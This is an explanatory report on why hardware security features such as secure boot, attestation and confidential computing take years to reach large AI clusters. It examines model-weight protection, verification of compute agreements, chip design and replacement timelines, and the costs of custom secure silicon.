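# Why hardware security features are slow to reach large AI clusters

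## What are these mechanisms, and when does one count as deployed?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Companies connect thousands of accelerators into a cluster, which trains or runs AI models as one machine. An accelerator can also have security circuits that hold secret keys, check the software the chip loads at start-up, or keep data out of reach of the rest of the computer. A hardware security mechanism is a protection or check that relies on physical features like these, in the chip, on its board or in the enclosure around it.

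Several organisations called for such mechanisms in May 2024. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) put trusted computing for accelerators first in a list of six security measures. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the nonprofit research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and leading AI companies. RAND found that they disagreed on many points but overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. Google DeepMind's May 2024 safety framework also mentioned TPUs with this capability, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by the blogger elsiejang1.

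As of December 2026, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of linked accelerators, encrypts every data path inside it, VentureBeat reports. Apple, Google and Meta all have confidential-computing services for inference (running a finished model) in production, according to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Yet few operators have shown publicly that such protection covers an entire large cluster. Some may be further along than outsiders can tell, because operators seldom publish their security settings. Even so, the deployment lag (the time from the decision to build a mechanism to its use across a whole cluster) is long.

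### One set of weights, from storage to answer

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Encrypting that file on disk and on the network is routine, but the weights normally have to be decrypted for use because the arithmetic needs the actual numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. OpenAI points out that the most sensitive keys on the internet can be kept permanently offline, but a model must be online to be of much use to anyone.

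Suppose a developer wants to run its model on rented accelerators. The weights are encrypted in storage, and a separate key service holds the key.

An accelerator has to start in a known state before it receives the model weights. A small part of the chip, the root of trust, holds secret keys from the time of manufacture, and all the other security checks build on it. The first check, secure boot, covers firmware, the low-level code that runs on the device itself. The chip runs firmware only if it carries a valid signature from an approved party, normally the manufacturer, so the chip will not start if an attacker has altered the firmware.

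The key service is elsewhere on the network and cannot directly check that this went well, so it relies on attestation, a signed statement from the device about its identity and the code it is running. The hardware computes a short digital fingerprint of each piece of software and signs the list with a key that traces back to the root of trust. The key service compares these fingerprints with the expected ones and releases the decryption key only if they match. This works only while the signing key stays secret, since anyone who extracts it can forge the statement. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe. A program with a flaw that prints out the weights would still pass the check, so somebody has to audit it beforehand.

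The decryption key goes to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change. In the simplest design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the TEE is in the accelerator, and the server's main processor (CPU) passes along the encrypted weights but cannot decrypt them. The accelerator decrypts the weights in its own private memory and disables debugging tools and performance counters, which an insider could otherwise use to look in. A user's question arrives encrypted, and the accelerator computes the answer and encrypts it before sending it out, while the weights remain in the accelerator. During training, the developer has to save the updated weights from time to time, so they must also be encrypted before they leave the accelerator.

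Confidential computing is the use of TEEs and attestation to protect data during processing. In one variant, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for a second TEE on the accelerator, which requires trusting both devices and the channel between them. An accelerator without a TEE can be attached to the CPU's TEE as a fallback, but elsiejang1 notes that this may be open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

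All of this concerns a single accelerator. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, far more than one chip's memory, so operators split a large model over many accelerators. These exchange intermediate results over the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips (such as Nvidia's NVLink) or between servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the security of those links outside the scope of their paper, along with training. That is a fair limit for a paper on design principles, but it means the paper covers little beyond the single accelerator.

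### Stopping thieves and satisfying inspectors

The developer in this example wanted protection from theft by hackers, its own staff or employees of the company that rents out the chips. Its users want similar protection for their questions and answers. Other proposals use much the same circuits to let outsiders verify or limit how someone's chips are used. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", additions to accelerators that could let the parties to an international agreement check each other's compliance without seeing each other's secrets.

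Secure boot matters most for this second purpose. System software constrains what a chip can do, so a chip that runs only approved software could log its own activity and sign the log with a key its owner cannot read. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat secure boot as a requirement for on-chip verification and confidential computing as useful but not required. Confidential computing would let an inspector test a company's model while assuring the company that the inspector could not take the model, and assuring the inspector that the company had neither seen nor altered the tests.

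Secure boot and attestation therefore serve both purposes. TEEs and encryption mainly serve the first, though they also make inspection easier to accept. Location verification and built-in limits on what a chip may run serve the second. Location verification infers a chip's approximate location from how quickly it answers a signed message.

How good the mechanism has to be depends on its purpose. A developer guarding its own weights wants the protection to work and will maintain it. In verification, the owner of the chips may be the one cheating, and could be a government with the hardware in its own building and plenty of time to tamper with it. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for secure boot that nobody can discreetly disable, and the FlexHEG proposal calls for designs that all sides can audit and that resist tampering by states. Verification also requires protecting more of the fleet,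 meaning all the accelerators an owner has installed. A developer can keep its most valuable weights on the protected chips, but a partly protected fleet is much less useful to an inspector, since a violator would do the forbidden work on the other chips. Baker and colleagues describe ways to monitor chips that lack good security features, including network taps and power meters, but these are separate devices with their own technical problems.

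Some of the groundwork exists. Baker and colleagues say certain on-chip security features are already common because of their ordinary cybersecurity benefits. They are more cautious about confidential computing on accelerators, calling existing implementations and uses "likely limited" and giving reasons to expect that attackers could break the current versions. Their main example of confidential computing used for outside checks is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software.

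### What RAND and OpenAI asked for in 2024

Whether a mechanism is good enough depends on the threat model, a statement of the attackers and attacks it has to resist. RAND's report provided a scale for this, from SL1 to SL5, which many later documents on AI security use.

| Security level | Attackers that a system at this level can likely stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
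| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (RAND says only that such a system could "plausibly" claim this) |

RAND first requires confidential computing at SL4, where it no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It sets three conditions. The TEE must include protection against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE may run only audited, signed code, specified in advance, that decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's response. Citing Nvidia's documentation for the H100, RAND said that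 GPU implementations of the time did not meet the first condition, so an operator in 2024 could have turned on everything the H100 offered and still fallen short of SL4.

In its main text, RAND calls confidential computing in GPUs "not production-ready as of this writing in mid-2024" but judges it feasible in the near term. RAND is less definite in the detailed appendix, where it describes the technology as still nascent and says that it "may not be 'production-ready'". RAND says it included the measure anyway because the experts agreed so strongly on its importance. In its summary, RAND lists confidential computing among urgent priorities, most of which it thought companies could achieve within about a year, but warns that this one was harder than the rest.

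OpenAI made a similar request. It wanted GPUs that can attest to their authenticity, weights that stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, and a unique cryptographic identity for each GPU, so that only chips belonging to authorised parties could decrypt a given model. It too called the technology nascent. It wrote that reaching the scale and performance that large language models need would take investment in both hardware and software, and that success was "far from given".

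RAND stated that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Among other measures, it proposed a new device modelled on the hardware security module, a sealed unit that guards cryptographic keys. The device would hold the entire model, permit inference and restricted fine-tuning, and have no way of outputting the weights. RAND knew of no existing implementation. It also left open how many such devices could work together on one model and whether they could share weights during training. Anyone building a large cluster with these devices would need to answer both questions.

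RAND wrote that the critical measures against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop, implement and deploy. This is only a rough estimate for SL5, because the sentence concerns the same attackers but does not name SL5, and the "e.g." makes five years an example more than a forecast. Five years from the report's publication would be 2029, so the absence of SL5 clusters in December 2026 does not suggest that anything has gone wrong. The delay in SL4-type confidential computing is harder to explain, because RAND expected it much sooner.

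A year later the estimate had not shrunk by much. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, wrote that if national security came to depend on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would "still be years away" from managing it. He proposed a government-led programme that would include research on cluster-level hardware security. The version of the essay on the website of IFP, a think tank, gives the effort two to three years. The programme was meant to have the tools ready in case they were needed, and Nevo did not assume that anyone would install all of them straight away.

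Some experts did not accept that the upper levels describe the right target. Opinions in RAND's interviews ranged from believing that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity most. Given the same evidence, an operator could reasonably decide to wait, and some of the lag may come from such decisions.

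### Five stages of deployment

Vendors, researchers and journalists use words such as "available", "supported" and "deployed" for quite different situations. The following five stages keep them apart.

1. **Announced.** A vendor has publicly promised the mechanism for a product or a date.
2. **Present in shipped silicon.** Customers have chips that physically contain the necessary circuits. If the circuits are missing at this point, no software update will add them.
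3. **Supported by released software.** The vendor has released firmware, drivers and tools with which an ordinary customer can use the mechanism, outside a private trial or preview.
4. **Switched on by an operator.** Someone runs real work under the mechanism's protection, on at least some machines.
5. **In use across a whole cluster.** Every accelerator that shares in the work runs with the mechanism on, the links between accelerators are covered where the threat model requires it, and the operator checks the results, for instance by refusing keys to any chip that fails attestation.

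Chip designers and factories determine when stage two happens, software teams determine when stage three happens, and the operator determines when the last two happen. But an operator can only switch on what the vendor supports at the size of machine it wants to run. Deployment lag covers all five stages and the design work before any announcement.

The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. According to elsiejang1, Nvidia shipped the feature in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024, which completed stage three. But Hopper, the H100's generation of accelerators, does not support confidential computing for large-scale training. In 2024, a company with ten thousand H100s could truthfully have said that its chips had the feature and that the software was out. It could have reached stage four by using the feature to protect a small inference service. It could not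 have reached stage five by protecting a training run across the whole cluster, however much it was willing to spend or slow down.

The same caution applies to the services that Apple, Google and Meta run. They are in production, which puts them at stage four at least, but that doesn't show what share of each company's accelerators work this way, or whether the clusters that train its largest models do. A stage also applies to only one mechanism and one threat model. The same cluster may have secure boot on every chip, confidential computing on a few servers, and nothing that would stop an attacker who can open the case.

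## How long does a new chip feature take to reach most of the machines?

Some mechanisms need circuits that no accelerator on sale yet has. For these, a chip company must design and manufacture a new accelerator, and operators must buy enough of them that the old chips no longer matter. Design and replacement can each take several years. Design is slow because chipmakers have few chances to change a plan. Replacement time depends on how fast the industry is growing and whose computing the mechanism has to cover.

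### From architecture to volume production

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) lists thirteen steps between the first plan for a chip and its mass production. (EDA, or electronic design automation, is the software engineers use to design chips.) In the first step, planning, managers decide what the chip is for and set targets for its speed, power use, cost and launch date. In the architecture step, engineers divide the chip into blocks, give each block an area, and decide how much data must flow between them. The architecture step is the best time to add a security mechanism that affects many parts of the chip. Encrypting the traffic between accelerators, for example, takes space beside every link and adds a delay that the rest of the design has to allow for.

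Engineers then write the detailed design as register transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what each part of the chip does in every clock cycle. According to Wong and colleagues, only about 20–30% of the RTL in most large chips is the company's own new work. The rest comes from older designs or from suppliers that license ready-made blocks, including cryptographic ones. Adding a tested block is therefore much less work than inventing a mechanism that involves the memory and the interconnect.

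Verification overlaps with this work and can take up to 70% of the total effort. Engineers simulate the chip with millions of random inputs, and they use mathematical proof for critical properties, such as that only privileged software can reach a certain register. Each new security feature adds more verification work because engineers have to check the feature and its interactions with other parts of the chip.

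After the RTL freeze, engineers can change the chip's design only to fix bugs, and each fix must pass a strict review. If a security mechanism needs new circuits that are not in the design by then, it has to wait for a later chip.

After the freeze, software converts the RTL into logic gates, and engineers place and wire them and check timing, power and manufacturing rules. They then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Fabrication takes three to four months. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and packages the processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. Packaging can delay a new chip for reasons unrelated to its design. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, describes this memory as perhaps the tightest limit on production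 in late 2025. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of the memory that year, by value, and a similar share of the most advanced packaging capacity.

When the first chips come back, engineers test them on special boards and usually find faults. The first version rarely goes into production, so most projects need at least one respin, another manufacturing round with corrected masks (the stencils for printing circuits). A full pass through the factory takes three to four months, on top of the time to find and fix the fault. Wong and colleagues put the delay from a respin at "months" and estimate that a three-month delay costs billions of dollars in the current market. A manager with doubts about a new security block close to the freeze therefore has a strong reason to leave it for the next generation.

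IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that manufacturers mount the working chips on boards and build the boards into servers. Production then climbs over several quarters. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and, five quarters later, about 420,000 H100s and closely related H200s combined. Chips also take time to install after they are sold, and Epoch AI assumes about three months between sale and first use.

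It is hard to estimate how long the whole sequence takes because chip companies keep their schedules private. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia does not publish its design timelines, but that some sources give three years from design to rollout for a major architecture change. If that figure is right, fabrication takes only about a tenth of the total, and most of the time passes before tape-out.

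### The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years

Petrie and Aarne were designing "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" that would let parties to an agreement check each other's computing. Putting the checking circuits inside the accelerator is more secure, because signals that never leave the chip are much harder for an attacker to alter. But it requires the manufacturer's help and cannot protect existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimated the resulting wait by adding two ranges.

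The estimated design time is 1 to 4 years, from when the manufacturer begins active work until the change is in all leading accelerator designs. The estimated replacement time is 2.7 to 3.9 years, from the launch of a new generation until the old one is no longer useful for frontier development (work on the most capable models). Adding the two ranges gives 3.7 to 7.9 years.

The range for design time is uncertain, and its source calls it a "rough estimate." One year looks very optimistic. Two passes through the factory would take six to eight months of that year, leaving time only for a small addition that reaches each design shortly before the freeze, and every leading company would have to manage this at about the same time. Using the three-year figure instead gives a total of 5.7 to 6.9 years, which seems a more realistic reading of the same evidence.

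The replacement range is only loosely connected to the data behind it. Petrie and Aarne attribute it to Epoch AI's analysis of Nvidia chips, which covers something slightly different. Epoch AI found there that older generations tend to fall below half of all installed computing power about four years after their introduction. A separate analysis from March 2025 is closer to Petrie and Aarne's question. In it, Epoch AI measured the time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and found a median of 3.9 years, with individual designs between 2.3 and 4.5. The analysis covers only chips from Nvidia's V100 (2017) onwards, so it includes few generations.

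Adding the two ranges also overstates the wait a little. The company that finishes first can start selling protected chips while its competitors are still designing theirs, so buyers replace some older chips during the design period.

Even the low end of this range was too long to meet one of Petrie and Aarne's design goals, which was to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data-centre projects of the late 2020s. If manufacturers had begun work when the report came out in April 2025, protected chips would have replaced the others sometime between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Much of the report therefore concerns firmware changes and retrofits (parts added to existing hardware).

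### How quickly new chips outweigh old ones

We can estimate how long a new feature takes to reach most machines from the growth rate of total computing power. Suppose that operators have installed computing power of C on the day the new chips go on sale, and that none of it has the feature. If total computing power grows by a factor of G each year, it reaches C × Gᵗ after t years. If every chip installed from that day has the feature, the part without it is still C, so its share of the total is C ÷ (C × Gᵗ) = G⁻ᵗ. The true share is slightly lower because some old chips break or are retired.

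Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia's installed data-centre chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year from 2019 to the end of 2024. At that rate, the share of computing power without the feature is 43% after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three. Across the growth rate's 90% confidence interval, 2.2 to 2.5, the three-year share only varies from about 9% to 6%.

More recent figures are somewhat higher and also cover other companies' chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also estimates that capacity across all major chip designers has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period includes the rush of 2023, when the capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024, these quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. It sees some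 signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. A growth rate of 2.6-fold a year is therefore a reasonable choice for late 2026.

| Yearly growth in computing power (G) | New chips with the feature | Share without it after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until 10% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (slower growth) | All | 67% | 44% | 30% | 5.7 |
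| 2.3 (Nvidia, 2019–2024) | All | 43% | 19% | 8% | 2.8 |
| 2.6 (latest) | All | 38% | 15% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 3.3 (all designers since 2022) | All | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1.9 |
| 2.3 | Half | 72% | 59% | 54% | Never |

The table includes a row for slower growth because the boom may not last. Petrie and Aarne doubt that growth can continue at this pace after 2030, when AI would begin to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity production. At 1.5-fold annual growth, operators would need almost six years to reduce the unprotected share to 10%. A slump in AI investment would therefore delay the spread of a security feature even if every new chip had it.

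A feature spreads more slowly if only some new chips have it. If total computing power grows by a factor of G each year and a fraction p of new computing power has the feature, the share without it after t years is 1 − p × (1 − G⁻ᵗ). This share never falls below 1 − p, so if half of new computing power has the feature, the share without it stays above 50%.

Nvidia's newest product, the Vera Rubin rack, encrypts all its internal data paths. When Epoch AI looked at the market in October 2026, Nvidia had only recently begun shipping Rubin chips and had recorded no Rubin sales for the quarter ending in July. Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of installed AI computing power. If it sold only Rubin from January 2027, its share of sales stayed at two-thirds, and no other company offered anything comparable, about 59% of the world's AI computing power would still lack this encryption at the end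 of 2027, and about 43% at the end of 2028. These figures assume that total computing power grows 2.6-fold a year. The real figures will probably be higher, because customers keep buying an older generation for some time after a new one appears.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show this last effect. Hopper, the H100's generation, had almost no share of Nvidia's installed computing power at the end of 2022, 33% a year later and 77% at the end of 2024. Total computing power grew about 1.7-fold in the first of those years and 4.6-fold over both, so the formula predicts that 60% of it would come from other generations after one year and 22% after two. The estimates are 67% and 23%. The formula overstates Hopper's share in the first year, when operators were still installing the previous generation, Ampere, but is almost exact by the second. Ampere had spread similarly, from 4% in the second quarter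 of 2020 to 79% two years later. For these estimates, Epoch AI had direct data on only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales and assumed that the rest had the same mix of chips.

A feature can be present in most installed chips without being used. By the end of 2024, about three-quarters of Nvidia's installed computing power came from chips with Hopper's circuits for confidential computing, but those circuits could not protect large-scale training. The formula describes how fast chips with the feature spread (stage two) and sets an upper limit on stages four and five.

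Developers can be slow to adopt hardware features even when these make training faster. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* looked at FP16 and BF16, two compact number formats that need chip support. Each was used in half of model training around the third year and became the default within five. A security feature doesn't speed up training, so there is little reason to expect developers to adopt it faster without some other pressure to do so.

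### One cluster or everyone's computing

The owner of a set of weights can avoid most of the replacement time, because it needs the feature in only one company's accelerator and enough of those accelerators for one cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold over 30,000 H100s in the chip's second quarter on the market, enough to fill three clusters of 10,000. The largest clusters take longer. Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, was running by September 2024 according to Epoch AI, about two years after the first H100 sales. With three years for design, an owner could therefore have its weights on protected hardware in three to five years, depending on the size of the cluster, though the software may not be ready by then.

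Confinement is harder for a popular model, because a company that serves hundreds of millions of users needs copies of the weights on a large part of its fleet. The replacement formula then applies to that fleet, though it may turn over faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, only 25% of a fleet would lack the feature after one year and 6% after two. OpenAI could not easily speed this up by dropping old chips, because it reportedly rents most of its computing on long contracts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* infers from these contracts that chips stay in OpenAI's fleet for several years.

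A scheme to verify everyone's computing needs the feature in every leading chip design, so it has to wait for the slowest company to add it. Huawei made roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, through a manufacturing chain separate from TSMC's. If only Huawei left the feature out, the share of chips worldwide without it could still become quite small. But an agreement that includes China would need to cover Huawei's chips, so the worldwide share is a poor guide to whether such an agreement can work.

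The old chips also don't disappear. At the start of 2026 the world had AI chips equal to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If every new chip from then on had a verification feature and the total grew 2.6-fold a year, the old chips would make up 6% of the total after three years. Except for any that broke, they would all still exist, and 15 million H100s' worth of computing is roughly fifty times what the largest data centre had in June 2025. Chips break slowly, too. In its model of the stock of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumes an average life of five years, based on published estimates that range from three to more than nine.

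How much the remaining old chips matter depends on what the agreement is trying to prevent. Petrie and Aarne chose usefulness for frontier development as their test. That is sensible if the worry is the next record-breaking model, since developers want the newest chips, which do more work per dollar and per watt. The test doesn't work if the agreement forbids a fixed level of capability. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts more efficient algorithms among the main threats to governance through computing power. As algorithms improve, an old chip can do things that once needed many new ones, so a fleet too weak for frontier development may still be able to exceed the limit. Under such an agreement, inspectors would need another way to watch the old chips, or would have to wait for most of them to fail.

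### Has anything become faster since?

Ansari also gives an estimate, dated April 2026, of 18 months to 4 years for research and development, then another 4 years until deployment is widespread enough. The total of 5.5 to 8 years is close to the upper part of Petrie and Aarne's range. This agreement is weak evidence because Ansari takes the numbers from earlier work by Onni Aarne and colleagues, and Aarne also worked on the 2025 estimate. The earlier work concerned chips that count their own arithmetic operations, and Ansari extends its timing to cryptographic proof of how a model was trained and to limits enforced by the hardware.

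The growth figures suggest that four years is a cautious estimate for the feature's spread. At the latest growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the unprotected share would fall to 10% in about 2.4 years and to 2% in four, provided that all new chips had the feature. Ansari worries more that the whole process takes about as long as the period in which hardware rules would work. Such rules are practical while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects this concentration to weaken.

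Chip companies now release new products more often. Nvidia sold its first B200s in late 2024, moved most of its sales to the B300 during 2025 and began shipping Rubin in 2026. A security team that misses one freeze may therefore wait about a year for the next product, compared with about two years between Hopper and Blackwell (the generation of the B200 and B300). But products arrive yearly because several projects run at the same time, and each project may still take longer than a year. An update within a generation, such as the B300, also presumably has less room for new circuits than a new architecture.

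AI-assisted design could shorten the years before tape-out. Wong and colleagues report that AI tools already speed up the search through possible architectures, a task that suits them because software can score each option for performance, power and area. They also describe chip companies under immense pressure to cut validation cycles "from years to months". But chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and the productivity of design teams by about 20%, so a new design would take about 25% more effort each year. The companies also struggle to hire enough verification engineers. AI tools may so far have done more to keep schedules from getting longer than to shorten them, though that could change quickly if the tools take over much of verification.

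Design tools do not shorten the three to four months that wafers spend in the factory, increase the supply of memory, or speed up the replacement of older chips. Even if engineers could add a feature to every new leading accelerator tomorrow, it would still take more than two years at current growth rates for 90% of the world's AI computing power to have it.

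## What does custom security silicon cost, and who pays?

A new security feature usually has to wait for a chip that the manufacturer was going to make anyway. A buyer with special needs could instead commission a separate secure accelerator. The main obstacle is the engineering cost, which the designer pays once, however many chips the factory makes. For a small market, this cost can nearly double the price of each accelerator.

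### Where half a billion dollars goes

In August 2026, industry sources estimated that designing an advanced AI chip costs about $500 million, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers*. Experts gave Reuters a similar figure in early 2025, and Kowatek's *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* reports that they thought supporting software and hardware might double it.

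The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) gives a higher estimate, $725 million to develop a fairly large 2nm chip, as Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. (Names such as 2nm and 28nm refer to generations of manufacturing technology, called nodes, and smaller numbers are newer.) IBS attributes about $314 million of the total to software and about $154 million to verification, which leaves about $257 million for everything else.

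Taiwan's *Commercial Times* reported the same $725 million in June 2025, citing supply-chain sources. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) describes it as the cost of developing one chip, while TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per-wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) describes it as the cost of bringing the whole 2nm process to mass production. The figure is probably the IBS number again, so it shouldn't count as a second estimate.

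IBS assumed a company with no earlier designs to reuse and no AI-based design tools, but real companies have both. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* concludes that such figures are inflated but of the right order of magnitude. IBS cut its own estimate for a 16/14nm chip from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018. Semiconductor Engineering suggests that a similar correction would cut IBS's 5nm figure from $542 million to about $280 million. The same proportional cut would reduce $725 million to roughly $375 million, so $500 million is a fair round number for a leading AI chip.

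The designer's own staff may account for a small part of this cost. In early 2025, OpenAI had 40 people working with the chip company Broadcom on its first accelerator, according to The Decoder. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) put the time from the first hiring to tape-out at about 16 months. Forty people working for 16 months would supply about 53 person-years of labour. At a generous $1 million per person-year, that comes to $53 million, or about a tenth of $500 million. Partners and suppliers do much of the remaining work. An Arm manager told Semiconductor Engineering that one customer had saved 80 engineering years by starting from Arm's ready-made designs. Arm sells those designs, so the example is unlikely to be typical, but it helps explain why companies pay for licences.

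Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, and security features add to that work because engineers have to look for ways a secret could get out, as well as test that the chip does what it should. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) lists several, including malicious circuits hidden in the design and leaks through power use or timing. Engineers identify what needs protecting and from whom, write a test plan, and then build simulations and formal proofs, and much of this is still labour-intensive.

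AI may reduce the cost. OpenAI (2026) reports going from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with its own models speeding up parts of the work. The 16-month figure starts with hiring, which may explain the difference. But the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) warns that when AI produces designs quickly, verification takes a larger share of the effort.

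### Paying for the second attempt

A factory needs a set of masks before it can make a chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022) puts the price of a set at over $1 million for 28nm, over $10 million for 7nm and nearly $40 million for 3nm. A respin needs at least some new masks, usually for the critical layers, so it costs a lot even when the engineers change little. Intel's Ice Lake server processor needed many respins. Intel first powered on its successor, Sapphire Rapids, in June 2020 and was still revising the masks in mid-2022.

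Few projects avoid this expense. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on chips reported that their first silicon succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024. The historical level was around 30%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. In 2024, Siemens changed how it recruits participants, so the comparison with earlier years is less reliable. The sample is also fairly small, as only 320 participants worked on chips and 5% is about 16 people. However, processor and accelerator projects were strongly represented, which makes the result more relevant here.

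Siemens found no single cause for the fall. Logic errors remain a major reason for respins, but firmware and security problems have become more visible. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can fail even when every block of its chip passes its tests, because the blocks interact in ways nobody checked. Security features that involve memory, firmware and the interconnect can fail this way.

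For a small order, making the chips costs much less than designing them. IBS estimated that a 2nm wafer, the silicon disc that chips are made on, would cost around $30,000, up from about $20,000 at 3nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. A wafer has room for about 60 very large dies of 800 square millimetres each, and each die becomes one chip. If half of the dies work, each good one costs about $1,000.

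At that rate, 20,000 accelerators need about 670 wafers. TechNode expected TSMC to have capacity for 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, so the order would take only about 2% of one month's capacity, but Apple, AMD, Amazon, Google and others had already booked capacity. The small buyer also needs advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and a few large companies use nearly all of the supply of both. Memory used in a special secure chip can't go into a standard one, so a chipmaker short of memory would want to make at least as much profit from that memory in the secure chip as in the standard one.

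### Five million chips or twenty thousand

If a design costs $500 million, that comes to $100 per chip when 5 million are made and $25,000 per chip when 20,000 are made. An H100 cost about $30,000 according to Baker and colleagues, so the design cost would add 0.3% to the price of such a chip in the first case and 83% in the second.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that buyers would accept their proposal if it added 1–2% to the cost of a whole data centre in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if it had high-level support. The table applies these percentages to the price of the accelerator alone to show how many chips a company would have to sell to recover its design costs. It includes a cheaper case, in which the company adapts an existing accelerator for an assumed $50 million, enough for a new set of 3nm masks and a little engineering.

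| Accepted price increase | Extra per $30,000 accelerator | Sales needed to recover $500 million | Sales needed to recover $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 | 1,670,000 | 167,000 |
| 2% | $600 | 833,000 | 83,000 |
| 5% | $1,500 | 333,000 | 33,000 |
| 20% | $6,000 | 83,000 | 8,300 |

A market of 20,000 chips cannot support a new design at any of these levels. It could support an adapted design only if buyers accepted a price increase of more than 8%. The sealed device that RAND imagined for SL5, which would hold an entire model and never output its weights, has a severe form of this problem because it would need a lot of new engineering and would probably have few customers at first.

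Chip companies usually develop one architecture and derive a family of parts from it, rather than making a separate product for each small market, as a Siemens director explained to Semiconductor Engineering. A security feature in the shared architecture costs very little per chip. If it costs $50 million to design and verify, and the company sells 5 million chips, buyers pay $10 per chip for that work. If each good die costs $1,000, a block that takes up 1% of the area adds about another $10.

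Everyone who buys the chip pays this small amount, including customers who never turn the feature on. One important customer may be enough to persuade the manufacturer to add a feature, as happened with Nvidia's confidential computing. But the manufacturer also risks a multibillion-dollar delay like the one Wong and colleagues describe. If a new feature raises the chance of a $2 billion delay by one percentage point, the expected loss is $20 million, which is large compared with the cost of the feature itself. So the manager of a mass-market chip can have good reason to refuse a feature even when it adds almost nothing to the cost of each chip.

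A custom design adds proportionally less to the largest operators' spending. A company that buys a million accelerators at $30,000 each spends $30 billion, and a $500 million design would add less than 2%. Such a company can afford its own chip, but it must also pay for the software and respins.

### Inside the accelerator, beside it, or shared

A designer can put the security circuits in the accelerator die itself. Confidential computing more or less requires this, because the circuits have to encrypt data as it leaves the chip and block access to memory while the chip is working. Putting them on the die also keeps signals out of an attacker's reach. According to Petrie and Aarne, it helps secure the supply chain too, because the same masks print the accelerator and its security circuits, so a thief can't divert chips before they have the protection.

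A drawback of building security hardware into the accelerator is that every correction happens at the accelerator's prices and on its schedule. Outsiders also find it difficult to audit circuits that are spread through a proprietary chip. The basic features are still widely adopted. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features needed for on-chip governance. CNAS cautioned that commercial versions are not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

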